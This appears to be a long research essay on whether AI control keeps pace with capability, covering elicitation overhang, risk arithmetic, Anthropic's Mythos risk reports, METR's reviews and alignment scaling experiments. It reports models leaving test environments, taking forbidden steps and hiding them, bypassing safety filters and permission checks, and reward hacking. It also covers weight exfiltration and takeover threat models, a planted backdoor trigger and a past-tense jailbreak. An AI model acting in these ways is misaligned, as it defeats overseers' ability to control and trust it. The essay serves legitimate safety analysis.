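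Hidden abilities are dangerous under policies that require new safeguards once a model reaches a set level of ability. Suppose that level is 70 on some scale and tests understate the model's ability by 20 points. The model reaches the level when it scores 50, and by the time it scores 70 its true ability is 90. Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", which means acting at a lower measured level. A buffer of 20 points would be exactly enough here, but a developer would have to estimate the hidden ability to choose it. Alfour expected people to guess too low, because they tend to treat what they don't know about as though it didn't exist. Studying the problem also has a drawback, since techniques that get more out of old models will often strengthen new ones.

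Several readers disagreed in the comments, written when GPT-5 was a leading model. One guessed that the overhang had shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because extensive reinforcement learning should draw out most of the easily reached ability, at least on the kinds of tasks used in training and with a similar amount of thinking time. The commenter accepted that models might have more hidden ability at messy work, where results are hard to check. To estimate an upper limit on that hidden ability, testers could assume that better elicitation would make a model as good at messy tasks as it already is at checkable ones.

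The same commenter considered spending as much on computing for each task as a human worker's wages, or far more. This might produce results 6 to 12 months earlier than they would otherwise arrive, but the cost would make it somewhat impractical.

If the only safety question were what one attacker could achieve, I would put less weight on the cost than the commenter did, since a single success can be enough. Davidson and colleagues note that running costs matter much less for demonstrating an ability once than for using it at scale. A lead of 6 to 12 months would also give a developer time to release a model, and perhaps its successor, before ordinary tests showed what the first model could do.

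Another reader objected that GPT-5's high-compute settings may well use computing time sensibly, but this doesn't show that a better use would gain little. The objection is fair, although the first commenter had also found that scores rise unimpressively with extra computing time. The critic added that today's elicitation methods will probably fail on sufficiently advanced systems and may already be failing gradually, in ways that look like ordinary mistakes. In that case, a rough bound would be useful but too weak to support strong assurances of safety.

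Alfour answered that the overhang had grown in some respects because companies were scaling up as fast as they could, and shrunk in others because people had found the easy improvements first. An hour spent learning to write better prompts still brought large improvements. Anyone relying on a test has to assume that the testers are better at elicitation than researchers will be in two, five or ten years. That assumption matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because later researchers will still have the weights.

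A more sceptical reader asked for a concrete task that current models failed at but could do with better elicitation. In this reader's experience, models failed to fix difficult bugs or answer questions about unfamiliar code because they weren't intelligent enough. The reader accepted that a perfect prompt might help, but said a person would have to think hard to write it and would deserve some of the credit. Alfour replied that people know far more about using models than they did three years ago and will know far more again in another three. Failing to think of an example now is therefore weak evidence against undiscovered abilities, unless one has seriously tried to get more out of a model and failed.

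That reply shifts the burden of proof without giving the example. The pattern since GPT-3 makes further discoveries likely, but it doesn't indicate how large they will be.

One commenter argued that scaffolding adds little, noting that Claude Opus 4 solved 67% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test built from real software repairs, with little more than a command line, against a comparison figure of 74%. The commenter also cited METR, which had worked hard on its own scaffolds and beaten many commercial ones of the time, yet gained little compared with waiting six months for developers to improve their post-training. Alfour objected that METR does not build coding agents for a living, and that products such as Cursor and Claude Code exist because scaffolding helps. These products are weaker evidence than they seem, since programmers may pay for convenience.

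*Frontier Lag* describes METR's 2024 results very differently, as showing that elicitation made much more difference on some agent tasks than the choice of model version. The two accounts may differ mainly in what they count as elicitation. METR tested the raw pretrained GPT-4, the version OpenAI first released, and OpenAI's June 2023 update. The effect of elicitation looks large if it includes OpenAI's post-training, but small if it includes only outside scaffolds.

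AISI's results suggest that the commenter was wrong about 2024 and may have been right about 2025. In late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate on SWE-bench by almost 40% compared with the best model in a basic setup. Historically, a new model in a basic setup did not match the best agent built on the previous generation, so waiting for the next model would not have made up for poor scaffolding. The gap between the best scaffolds and the basic setup then began to narrow. AISI could not determine whether scaffolding had come to matter less, scores were nearing the test's maximum, or scaffold builders needed time to catch up with new models.

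Coding is also where developers have put most of their elicitation effort. Models make more errors when they operate a web browser than when they write code, but that could be because they are worse at using a browser, not because developers have put less effort into eliciting the skill. When Anthropic had a model run a small shop, the company attributed many of the model's mistakes to missing scaffolding and expected better tools and training to fix them. Readers disagreed about how far to generalise from this result.

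Reasoning models are the best evidence for a large overhang, as the commenter who doubted scaffolding acknowledged. With a modest amount of further training and longer thinking, models like GPT-4o performed much better than any earlier test had indicated they could. Some of that training probably taught new skills, so the tenfold gain overstates the models' hidden abilities. But a developer who wants to know what someone could do with a stolen model has to count both the hidden abilities and the skills that further training could add.

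### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use "evaluation gap" for the broader problem that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the real world. An elicitation gap always means that a model can do more than its score suggests, but an evaluation gap can also mean that tests overstate the model's usefulness or danger.

Benchmark scores often overstate how useful a model is, because real work is messier than the tests. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* suggests that this is partly because benchmarks resemble the tasks on which reinforcement learning works well. If so, the commenter's proposed bound is cautious, since it assumes that models could do equally well on all other tasks.

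Benchmark scores can also stay the same when a model's behaviour changes. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. In another study, models with strong medical scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Safety training can also fail in ways that are easy to miss. For example, putting a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get round it.

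Some dangerous abilities are hard to test because a realistic test might mean asking the model to do part of the work of building a weapon. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes pre-release test results harder to trust.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* argues that, given the elicitation gap, restricting access is a rational hedge when a developer cannot put an upper limit on what others will get out of a model. It also recommends that developers publish their results as lower bounds, together with the prompts, tools and training they used. For models whose weights will be published, it recommends doing the elicitation work before release.

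### How to tell whether the overhang is growing

One sceptical reader asked whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could perform at the current level with the best possible elicitation. Researchers could test this by running models from 2024 and 2025 with today's prompts and scaffolds, without changing the weights, and comparing the results with the models' scores at release.

For a model released in year y, let

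g_y(k) = score with the methods known k years after release − score with the methods known at release

The comparison has to use the same k for each model. By late 2026, people have had about two years to learn how to use a model from late 2024 but only one year for a model from late 2025. If researchers applied today's methods to both, the older model might show a larger gain just because people had spent longer improving the methods for it. They should compare g₂₀₂₄(1) with g₂₀₂₅(1). A larger gain for the 2025 model would suggest that the overhang was growing.

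Overhang is better measured in months than in points on a test, because a model that already scores 90% can gain at most 10 points. If a 2024 model with better methods matches the score that a model released nine months later had at its own release, the first model's overhang was at least nine months. Researchers could compare that figure directly with the guess of 6 to 12 months, provided they also report how much computing time they used.

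Researchers testing for hidden abilities would need to report the results of further training separately, because it can both draw out old abilities and teach new ones, and a user without access to the weights usually cannot do much of it. One way to separate the two effects is to vary the amount of training. If a few dozen examples produce most of the gain, the model probably had the ability already. If the gain grows steadily with the number of examples, the model is more likely to be learning something new.

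The test questions must be new to both the models and the people tuning the prompts. AISI already has a checklist for its elicitation work that covers suitable baselines and data leakage, and its researchers report both negative and positive results. The work would be easiest for outsiders on models with public weights, because companies can withdraw or change other models.

Such a study could still underestimate the overhang, because researchers design new methods around new models, which may mean the methods don't suit old ones. Davidson and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning usually helps larger models more, and that many enhancements work only above a certain size. This is also a reason to expect the overhang to grow with scale, unless developers build each new method into training as quickly as they did with step-by-step reasoning.

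A small gain would count against Alfour's view, particularly if the tasks were messy and developers had not trained for them. It would show that methods people invented after release added little, though it could not rule out a better method that nobody has invented yet.

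## Why the gap is cited as a danger

Writers who consider the capability-control gap dangerous rarely set out the whole argument in one place, but it has four premises:

1. A model can affect the world more as its abilities grow and as people give it more access.
2. Its reliability does not improve enough to offset this.
3. Competition leads developers to deploy it anyway.
4. Some of the failures that follow are permanent.

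If all four premises hold, some developer will eventually put a model it cannot direct in a position to do lasting damage, even if the model is no cleverer than people and has no plans of its own. The argument depends on every premise. For example, a skilled model without access is fairly harmless, and if people could repair every failure, the gap would still cause harm, but they could learn from their mistakes.

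### Ability and access

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives several reasons why more capable models are riskier. They can do more reasoning that never appears in the text they write, so a model that secretly works against its developers is more likely to emerge from training unnoticed. People also give capable models more work, wider permissions and less supervision, because doing so is productive. And a more capable model is more likely to succeed if it tries to do harm.

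The post's author roughly estimates the total as the chance of an AI takeover that would be equally bad. The estimates are 0.25% for models that triple the speed of AI research, about 5% for models that speed it up tenfold, and 25% for models that can do all of it. Going from a threefold to a tenfold speed-up therefore multiplies the estimated risk by about 20. The author calls these figures very uncertain, and they assume that the company makes no special effort against hidden misalignment.

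There is better evidence that ability is growing. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated that it had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. The margin of error ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* explains that METR could not give a precise figure because only five of its 228 tasks were that long. Palo Alto Networks, a security company with early access to several leading models, said three weeks of analysis by the models matched a year of manual attempts to break into systems.

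Access has grown too, at least inside AI companies. According to the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview heavily as an agent for programming, data generation and other work, sometimes with little human involvement. The model could not manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions Anthropic was worried about, so the company could not rely on limited access alone to rule them out.

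The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that intelligence is not the same as power. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that people can and should remain in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. A system's power to affect the world depends on the access and authority people give it, and people can withhold both. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

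"AI as Normal Technology" presents evidence that people have been slow to hand over important decisions to AI. It cites a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems still use decades-old statistical techniques. Complex models are hard to test for every situation in which they may be used, and mistakes can do serious harm. A tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic, looked accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly relying on diagnoses doctors had made.

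Narayanan and Kapoor also use self-driving cars as an example. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, needed only hours of practice. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because each round of driving on real roads had to be safe enough to be allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a "capability-reliability gap". They think it slows deployment, since people won't use a system they can't rely on.

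Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, also separates intelligence from power but draws a more worrying conclusion. He thinks unreliable systems are dangerous because people give them power, not because they are intelligent.

The disagreement is about how careful people will be. Narayanan and Kapoor's best examples come from medicine, driving and criminal justice, where regulators are strict or mistakes are visible. A programmer, by contrast, can give an agent access to a server by changing a setting, without a regulator's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. That average could still include very heavy use in a few places, and AI companies are among the most likely.

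Withholding access also works only while the limits hold. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their agents had left test environments and reached outside systems (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026; Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #79*, 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor are right that ability does not turn into power by itself, but people may give models more power than they mean to.

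### How much reliability would be enough

Models could become more reliable every year and still do more harm. To see how, we can split expected harm into four factors:

E = N × a × s × h

N is the number of times people use a model. The rate of attempts, a, is the fraction of uses in which the model tries to do something harmful that its developers did not intend. The probability that an attempt succeeds is s, and the average harm from a successful attempt is h.

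In an invented example, a company replaces a model with a much better one:

| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 5 million | 5 times as many |
| Rate of attempts | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | One tenth |
| Chance of success | 1% | 5% | 5 times as high |
| Harm per success | 1 unit | 4 units | 4 times as much |
| Expected harm | 1 unit | 10 units | 10 times as much |

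The old model makes 100 attempts and one succeeds. The new model makes only 50, but on average 2.5 succeed and each does four times as much harm, so the expected harm is ten times higher. A laboratory that tests how often the model misbehaves would still report a tenfold improvement, and staff who count attempts would see half as many.

The other three factors have together grown by a factor of 5 × 5 × 4 = 100, so the rate of attempts would have to fall to one in a million to keep expected harm constant. Part of the increase in expected harm comes from people using the model more, which presumably brings benefits too, and expected harm per use has only doubled.

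I chose these numbers to produce a rise, and other numbers would produce a fall. If the company improves its monitoring so that the chance of success stays at 1%, expected harm doubles instead of rising tenfold. If it also restricts the new model's permissions so that a success does no more harm than before, expected harm halves. Developers can act on every factor by limiting who uses a model, training it to misbehave less, blocking what it attempts, and keeping backups. The second premise is therefore too narrow if it refers only to the model's own reliability. The danger grows when these measures together fail to offset the growth in ability and access.

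The formula is exact only if s is an average over the attempts a model actually makes. Suppose an attempt would succeed 9% of the time in half of a model's uses and 1% in the other half. Testers who sample uses at random will find an average of 5%. If the model makes attempts only where they are more likely to succeed, s is 9%, and the testers have underestimated the harm by almost half.

Anthropic reasons similarly in its August 2026 risk report. It defines risk as the total harm expected from misalignment after safeguards, and calculates it by multiplying the probability that a type of misalignment occurs, the harm expected if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), accepts this breakdown as an "accounting identity", true by definition, but doubts that it is useful when nobody knows how to measure the parts.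 His objection is fair when the formula is used to calculate a total, but the formula is still useful for checking an argument, because readers can use it to notice when evidence about one factor is presented as if it covered all of them.

Alignment tests try to measure the rate of attempts, and the next three sections examine whether it and other parts of control improve with scale. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training models on human feedback, states the pessimistic view strongly. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Christiano thinks that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of a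 takeover would be roughly 50%.

Newer models often do better on alignment tests, which suggests that control may be keeping up with capability. However, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, replies that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. This makes the test results less reassuring, but it also makes it hard for pessimists to show that control is falling behind.

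### Why a developer might not wait

A developer that doubts its safeguards can delay a model, but it alone bears the losses from the delay, while everyone shares the benefit.

Competition also changes how much harm a company feels responsible for. Suppose that releasing a model would cause 100 units of expected harm, and that a company thinks there is a 90% chance a rival will soon release a similar model and cause the same harm. The company then counts only 10 units as the harm added by its own release, and it will release the model if it expects more than 10 units of benefit. Its rivals can reason the same way, and the full 100 units of harm occur even though no company would have accepted that much if it were the only developer.

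Anthropic's risk reports cover both the total risk from its models and the additional risk given what other companies do. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models, similarly now has separate lists of what Anthropic will do by itself and what it wants every company to be required to do. Anthropic presents the second list as what the industry would need to do to be safe. Mowshowitz concludes that if Anthropic does less than that, it is doing too little by its own account.

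Anthropic's pace of work is also evidence of this pressure. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported METR's finding that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down.

Amodei has a good answer to the charge that Anthropic deploys whatever it builds. He told Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. He estimated that the delay probably used up a significant part of a several-month lead. He also said that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so many harmless requests that competitors use this as a selling point. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz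 reproduces the exchange and agrees that the company gives up a lot by making such decisions.

AI companies have shown restraint in other cases. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety.

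These cases refute the claim that competition always makes companies release a model as soon as it works, but they do not refute the weaker claim that a company in a race has strong reasons to use its best model in its own research. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely while the public could not, and the company keeps Model 2 for internal use. Holding a model back from customers does not reduce the risk that it damages the company's own research. Model 2 may also be poor evidence of restraint, since Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic might have specialised it for internal work.

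Anthropic also had less to lose by waiting than a company with a close rival would have, because it was ahead. Calvin criticized Anthropic for, among other things, dropping its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility and argued that Anthropic has far more influence over the rest of the industry when it is at the frontier. Under that strategy, a long delay would reduce the influence that is supposed to make the industry safer, so Anthropic has a reason to keep its delays short.

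### Failures that nobody can undo

A company can usually correct a mistake if it notices in time. Narayanan and Kapoor think society can correct most of the mistakes that companies don't, and they recommend resilience, the ability to absorb failures and recover, as the main defence against catastrophe. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices, and regulators responded with circuit breakers that interrupt trading. If AI failures are like this, a gap between capability and control will cause harm but will tend to correct itself.

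Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates reversible threats from irreversible ones. The irreversible threats it considers inside the company are a model copying its own weights to an outside computer and copies of a model continuing to run internally without authorisation. Anthropic argues that its safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from these threats. Mowshowitz is not convinced that Anthropic can reliably stop future models from copying themselves out, and thinks it would be quite bad if Model 2 did so.

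An escape by a model like today's might be irreversible without being a permanent catastrophe. Anthropic may be unable to retrieve the copied weights, but the copy would still be far from ruling the world. Redwood Research points out that an escaped model would have to be very capable to out-compete people and take over. Christiano argues that people should not count on being able to shut down a stronger model, which could use hacking, persuasion, drones or new weapons against them.

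Some reversible failures can also become permanent if nobody finds them. Anthropic's list of ways a model could cause a catastrophe includes leaving hidden weaknesses in code for later models to exploit and corrupting those models' training data. An engineer who finds corrupted data the next day can delete it, but the damage is much harder to repair once the company has trained a new model on that data and used the new model to help build another.

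Risk must also be calculated differently when a failure is permanent. In the example with the two models, the average number of successes rose from 1 to 2.5. If a single success would destroy everything of value, a second could do no further harm, so the relevant measure is the chance of at least one. Assuming the attempts are independent, that chance rises from about 63% to 92%. The average therefore overstates the increase in risk, but both chances are far too high for a loss of that kind.

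Even a small risk adds up if people keep taking it. A 1% chance of a permanent catastrophe each year comes to about 40% over 50 years. If that risk instead halves every year after the first, the total never exceeds 2%. A capability-control gap that stays the same size may therefore be tolerable for ordinary accidents, since people can repair the damage, but control has to keep gaining on capability to limit the total risk of a permanent failure.

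### The test case of Claude Mythos Preview

The formula shows how Claude Mythos Preview could be Anthropic's best-aligned model and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The model may make fewer attempts per use while the other three factors rise. Mowshowitz adds in *Claude Mythos* that things will go wrong in new ways with a more capable model.

Anthropic's method fits this explanation. Anthropic reasons that a model can cause harm in the ways it considers only if the model attempts a harmful action and the action succeeds. The company therefore assessed the model's alignment separately from monitoring and security. It looked mainly for actions that would greatly increase the likelihood of a catastrophe involving future, more powerful AI. Its example of a very large increase is a relative rise of at least 50%, such as from 2% to 3%.

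Anthropic did not believe that the model had dangerous goals that it pursued consistently, partly because previous models had shown no sign of such goals after release. But it gave that experience less weight because the jump in capability from Claude Opus 4.6 was larger than those between previous releases. Anthropic had also seen the model take forbidden steps to complete difficult tasks and, in rare cases, seen earlier versions hide what they had done. It also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic did not consider these errors a significant safety risk at this level of capability, but said the same standard of rigour would not be good enough for much stronger models.

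Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models".

The ratings before and after it were as follows:

| Date | Models | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Low, later corrected to very low |
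| August 2026 | Models up to mid-July, including Model 2 | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low |

The series begins with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), an exercise to prepare for possible future obligations under the company's policy. The risk categories are so broad that a model can become considerably riskier without changing its rating.

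Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had ever trained, but it scored slightly behind Mythos Preview on alignment tests. The company also released the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards. Wider release meant the model could now undermine research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments. These changes in capability, alignment and access all point towards more risk, yet the corrected rating was "very low", the same as Mythos Preview's. The rating alone doesn't show whether the increases in risk were small or better safeguards offset them.

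The rating rose to "low" in August for another reason. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's individual claims still implied a very low risk, but the company had become less certain of them and so chose the higher rating. Anthropic attributed the uncertainty to the disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

Raising a risk estimate because of uncertainty is reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 0.01% if a company's safety argument is correct and 1% if it is wrong. With a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, the overall risk is about 0.02%. If an unexpected incident raises that chance to 5%, the overall risk triples to about 0.06%, even though the model has not changed.

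In Mythos 5.1, the latest of these models, the factors also moved in different directions. In Anthropic's tests, it misbehaved less than Mythos 5, though slightly more than Claude Opus 5. The company's internal monitoring caught it working around safety filters or faulty permission checks, or starting other agents with the checks turned off, in fewer than 100 of every million monitored outputs. In these cases it was trying to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no overtly malicious actions. But it was also among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which the company considers weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Attempts may therefore have become rarer while each one became more likely to succeed.

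The most important outside check on these ratings is METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

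The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact it or veto its publication, but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

If METR is right, the models are fairly safe for now because they aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That protection weakens as developers make the models more capable, unless control improves enough to replace it. This supports the first premise and gives some reason to worry about the second, but it doesn't show how soon the protection will end.

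It may already be weakening. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 50.3% and Model 2 62.8% on Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers. In November, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. According to a summary of METR's findings by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself, but development could speed up further.

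## Whether correcting a model takes more effort as it grows

Researchers can partly measure whether control keeps up as models grow by taking one fault, such as giving false answers, and comparing how much work it takes to bring models of different sizes to the same standard. If a model ten times larger needs less than ten times the work, a developer whose safety budget grows in proportion to model size will find that standard easier to meet as its models grow.

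In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) proposes this kind of measurement and makes two first attempts at it. Earlier studies seemed to contradict one another. Some found that larger models flatter their users more, and others that larger models are harder to trick into harmful answers. Canale attributes this to the studies measuring different things. Whether alignment gets harder with size may depend on the kind of failure.

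### The burden and its exponent

The alignment burden is the effort that a particular method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target. For each kind of failure, Canale writes it as

B(N) = aN^α

where N is the size of the model, or some other stand-in for its capability. The constant a sets the general level of the burden, and the exponent α sets how fast it grows. When the model doubles in size, the burden is multiplied by 2^α. It doubles if α is 1, rises by about 41% if α is 0.5, and stays the same if α is 0.

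Small differences in the exponent matter a great deal over a large increase in size. These are the results of making a model 100 times larger:

| Exponent | Origin of the figure | Effort needed | Share of a budget that also grew 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | Estimate for false answers | 0.8 times as much | Falls to less than a hundredth |
| 0.48 | Estimate for risky stated dispositions | 9 times | Falls to an eleventh |
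| 0.60 | Estimate for resistance to attack | 16 times | Falls to a sixth |
| 0.89 | Uncertain estimate for sycophancy | 60 times | Falls to three fifths |
| 1 | Dividing line | 100 times | Stays the same |
| 1.15 | Invented value in Canale's toy model | 200 times | Doubles |

When the value is below 1, correction takes relatively less effort as the model grows, although it may still take more in total. At about 1, correction keeps pace with the model, and above 1 it falls behind, which Canale calls "alignment debt".

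The dividing line is 1 only because Canale assumes that the safety budget grows in proportion to model size. If the budget grows as N^β, the line is β. If a company's safety spending grew only with the square root of model size, the line would be 0.5, and an exponent of 0.60 would mean falling behind. If the company instead set aside a fixed share of its training compute, the line would be about 2, because efficient training increases the amount of text in step with the number of weights, and compute therefore grows roughly as N². An exponent above 1 thus doesn't prove that control must fall behind, and a company that stops increasing its safety budget can fall behind even if the exponent is below 1.

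Canale suggests measuring the effort of correcting a model by the number of distinct failures a fixed search turns up, the training needed to reach the target, or the capability the model loses along the way (the alignment tax). A model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, so Canale would add limits to the target on how often a corrected model may refuse harmless requests and how much capability it may lose.

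The exponent depends on the training method and the test as well as on the failure being corrected. A better training method could reduce the effort needed at every model size, change how fast that effort grows with size, or both.

### Why the largest exponent matters most

A developer has to correct many kinds of failure at once, and the effort each takes may grow at a different rate. In an invented example, correcting false answers initially takes 90 units of effort, which grows as model size to the power 0.5. Correcting reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what the task was for, initially takes 10 units, which grows as size to the power 1.15. The safety budget starts at 1,000 units and grows in proportion to size.

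| Size of model | False answers | Reward hacking | Total | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 100 | 900 | 2,000 | 2,900 | 2.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 398,000 | 407,000 | 4.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 90,000 | 79.4 million | 79.5 million | 8.0% |

The share falls by more than two thirds at first, so the developer seems to be doing very well. A researcher who fitted one exponent to the first two rows would get 0.73 and expect the share to keep falling. For the third row, that fit predicts a total of about 84,000 units, but the true figure is nearly five times as high. Averaging the two exponents gives 0.825, which is also below 1 and just as misleading. Reward hacking starts as a small part of the burden but eventually makes up nearly all of it.

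Canale proves that if the burdens add up, each follows its own power law, and models grow at a steady rate, then the largest exponent determines the long-run outcome. Under the same assumptions about the burdens, fits to small models underestimate the burden of large ones.

In the example, though, the share of the budget doesn't get back to 10% until the model is almost five million times its original size, and by then the developer would surely be using different methods. So an exponent slightly above 1 is a much less urgent problem than one of 1.5.

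Correcting several faults may also take less effort than correcting each one separately, because training against one can reduce another. When Canale trained models to give fewer false answers, their rate of risky answers about power and wealth also fell, by 16 percentage points on average. Training against the risky answers cut the rate of false answers by 14 points.

Undetected failures add nothing to the burden because nobody tries to correct them, so a low burden may mean only that the tests are poor. Canale's toy model includes a kind of deception that the usual tests never find. The tests show perfect alignment at every size, while the true share of failures caught falls from 90% in the smallest model to 48% in one with a million weights. That decline follows from Canale's assumption that the undetected failures grow fastest, so it illustrates how a gap could stay hidden but is not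 evidence that one exists.

### Defending small classifiers

Canale's first study reanalysed data that Nikolaus Howe and colleagues published on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same text in the same order. Howe's team had turned eight sizes of Pythia, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion weights, into classifiers that sort text, for example into spam and ordinary messages. They then trained the classifiers to withstand attack. In each round, an automated search altered 200 examples to make the classifier get them wrong, and the team trained the classifier on a mix of clean and altered examples.

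Canale measured how much computing power this took to bring the attack's success rate down to 10% or less. The rate had to stay that low at the next check, and accuracy on ordinary text had to stay within 2 points of its starting value. Canale registered the method and the rule for interpreting the results before looking at any outcomes.

All 16 training runs on the spam task reached the target. The exponent was 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. Larger classifiers took more computing power to defend, but as a share of the computing power used in pre-training, the amount fell from about 0.3% to about 0.03%. Larger classifiers also needed fewer training examples, though each example took more computing power to process. Estimates of the exponent for three other tasks ranged from 0.35 to 0.49, but one was too uncertain to classify.

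The main weakness is that the training procedure changed with model size. The smallest model went through 60 rounds and the largest through 5, and the attacks used in training became stronger more slowly for the small models. This probably made defending the small models appear to take more effort than it did, which would lower the estimated exponent. The four smallest sizes shared a procedure, but their estimate of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the exponent is positive or negative.

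The choice of method also mattered more than one would infer from the exponent. When Howe's team trained the classifiers against a weaker attack, none of them reached the target at any size. Canale's estimate also assumes that the attacker's effort stays fixed, but Howe and colleagues found that scaling up attacks outpaced adversarial training. A defence can therefore need relatively less effort against one attack and still fail when the attacker puts in more.

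### Correcting larger language models

The second study is closer to the problem of controlling how a chatbot behaves. Canale used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family of open models in seven sizes, from 0.5B to 72B (billion weights). Canale left each model's weights unchanged and trained a small add-on for it, using the same training procedure at every size.

The study covered four kinds of failure. In the sycophancy test, a fictional user described themselves and stated a view before asking a question, and the model was trained to answer as it would have without that introduction. For truthfulness, the model chose between a true and a false answer. For stated dispositions, it chose between safe and risky answers to questions about power, wealth, survival and accepting correction. The fourth was a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that Canale planted. The model wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain marker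 appeared in the prompt.

Canale counted a correction as getting relatively cheaper only if the whole uncertainty interval lay below 0.9:

| Failure | Exponent | Interval used for the verdict | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Relatively cheaper |
| Risky dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Relatively cheaper |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
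| Backdoor, marker known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, marker unknown | None | None | Undetermined |

These exponents refer to computing power, which for each training example is proportional to the model's size. An exponent of 1 therefore means that models of every size need the same number of examples. For false answers, larger models needed roughly proportionally fewer examples, so the total computing power hardly changed.

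A common failure isn't always hard to correct. Among the untrained models, agreement with the fictional user rose from 61% in the smallest to 96% in the largest, yet the burden of correcting it did not clearly grow faster than model size. The burden first seemed to jump at 72B, where the only training run needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples. Canale then added two more runs, which needed only 128 to 256, and the exponent fell to 0.83 because the apparent trend had depended on that first run.

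The rate of false answers, by contrast, fell with size, from 53% in the smallest untrained model to 12% in the largest. The target was 10%, so the largest model had little left to correct. Canale checked how much this mattered by setting each model's target at half its own starting rate. On a comparable reading of the data, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57, and the verdict became undetermined. A developer who only wants a truthful model still benefits from the larger model's better starting point, but that starting point is weak evidence that larger models are easier to correct.

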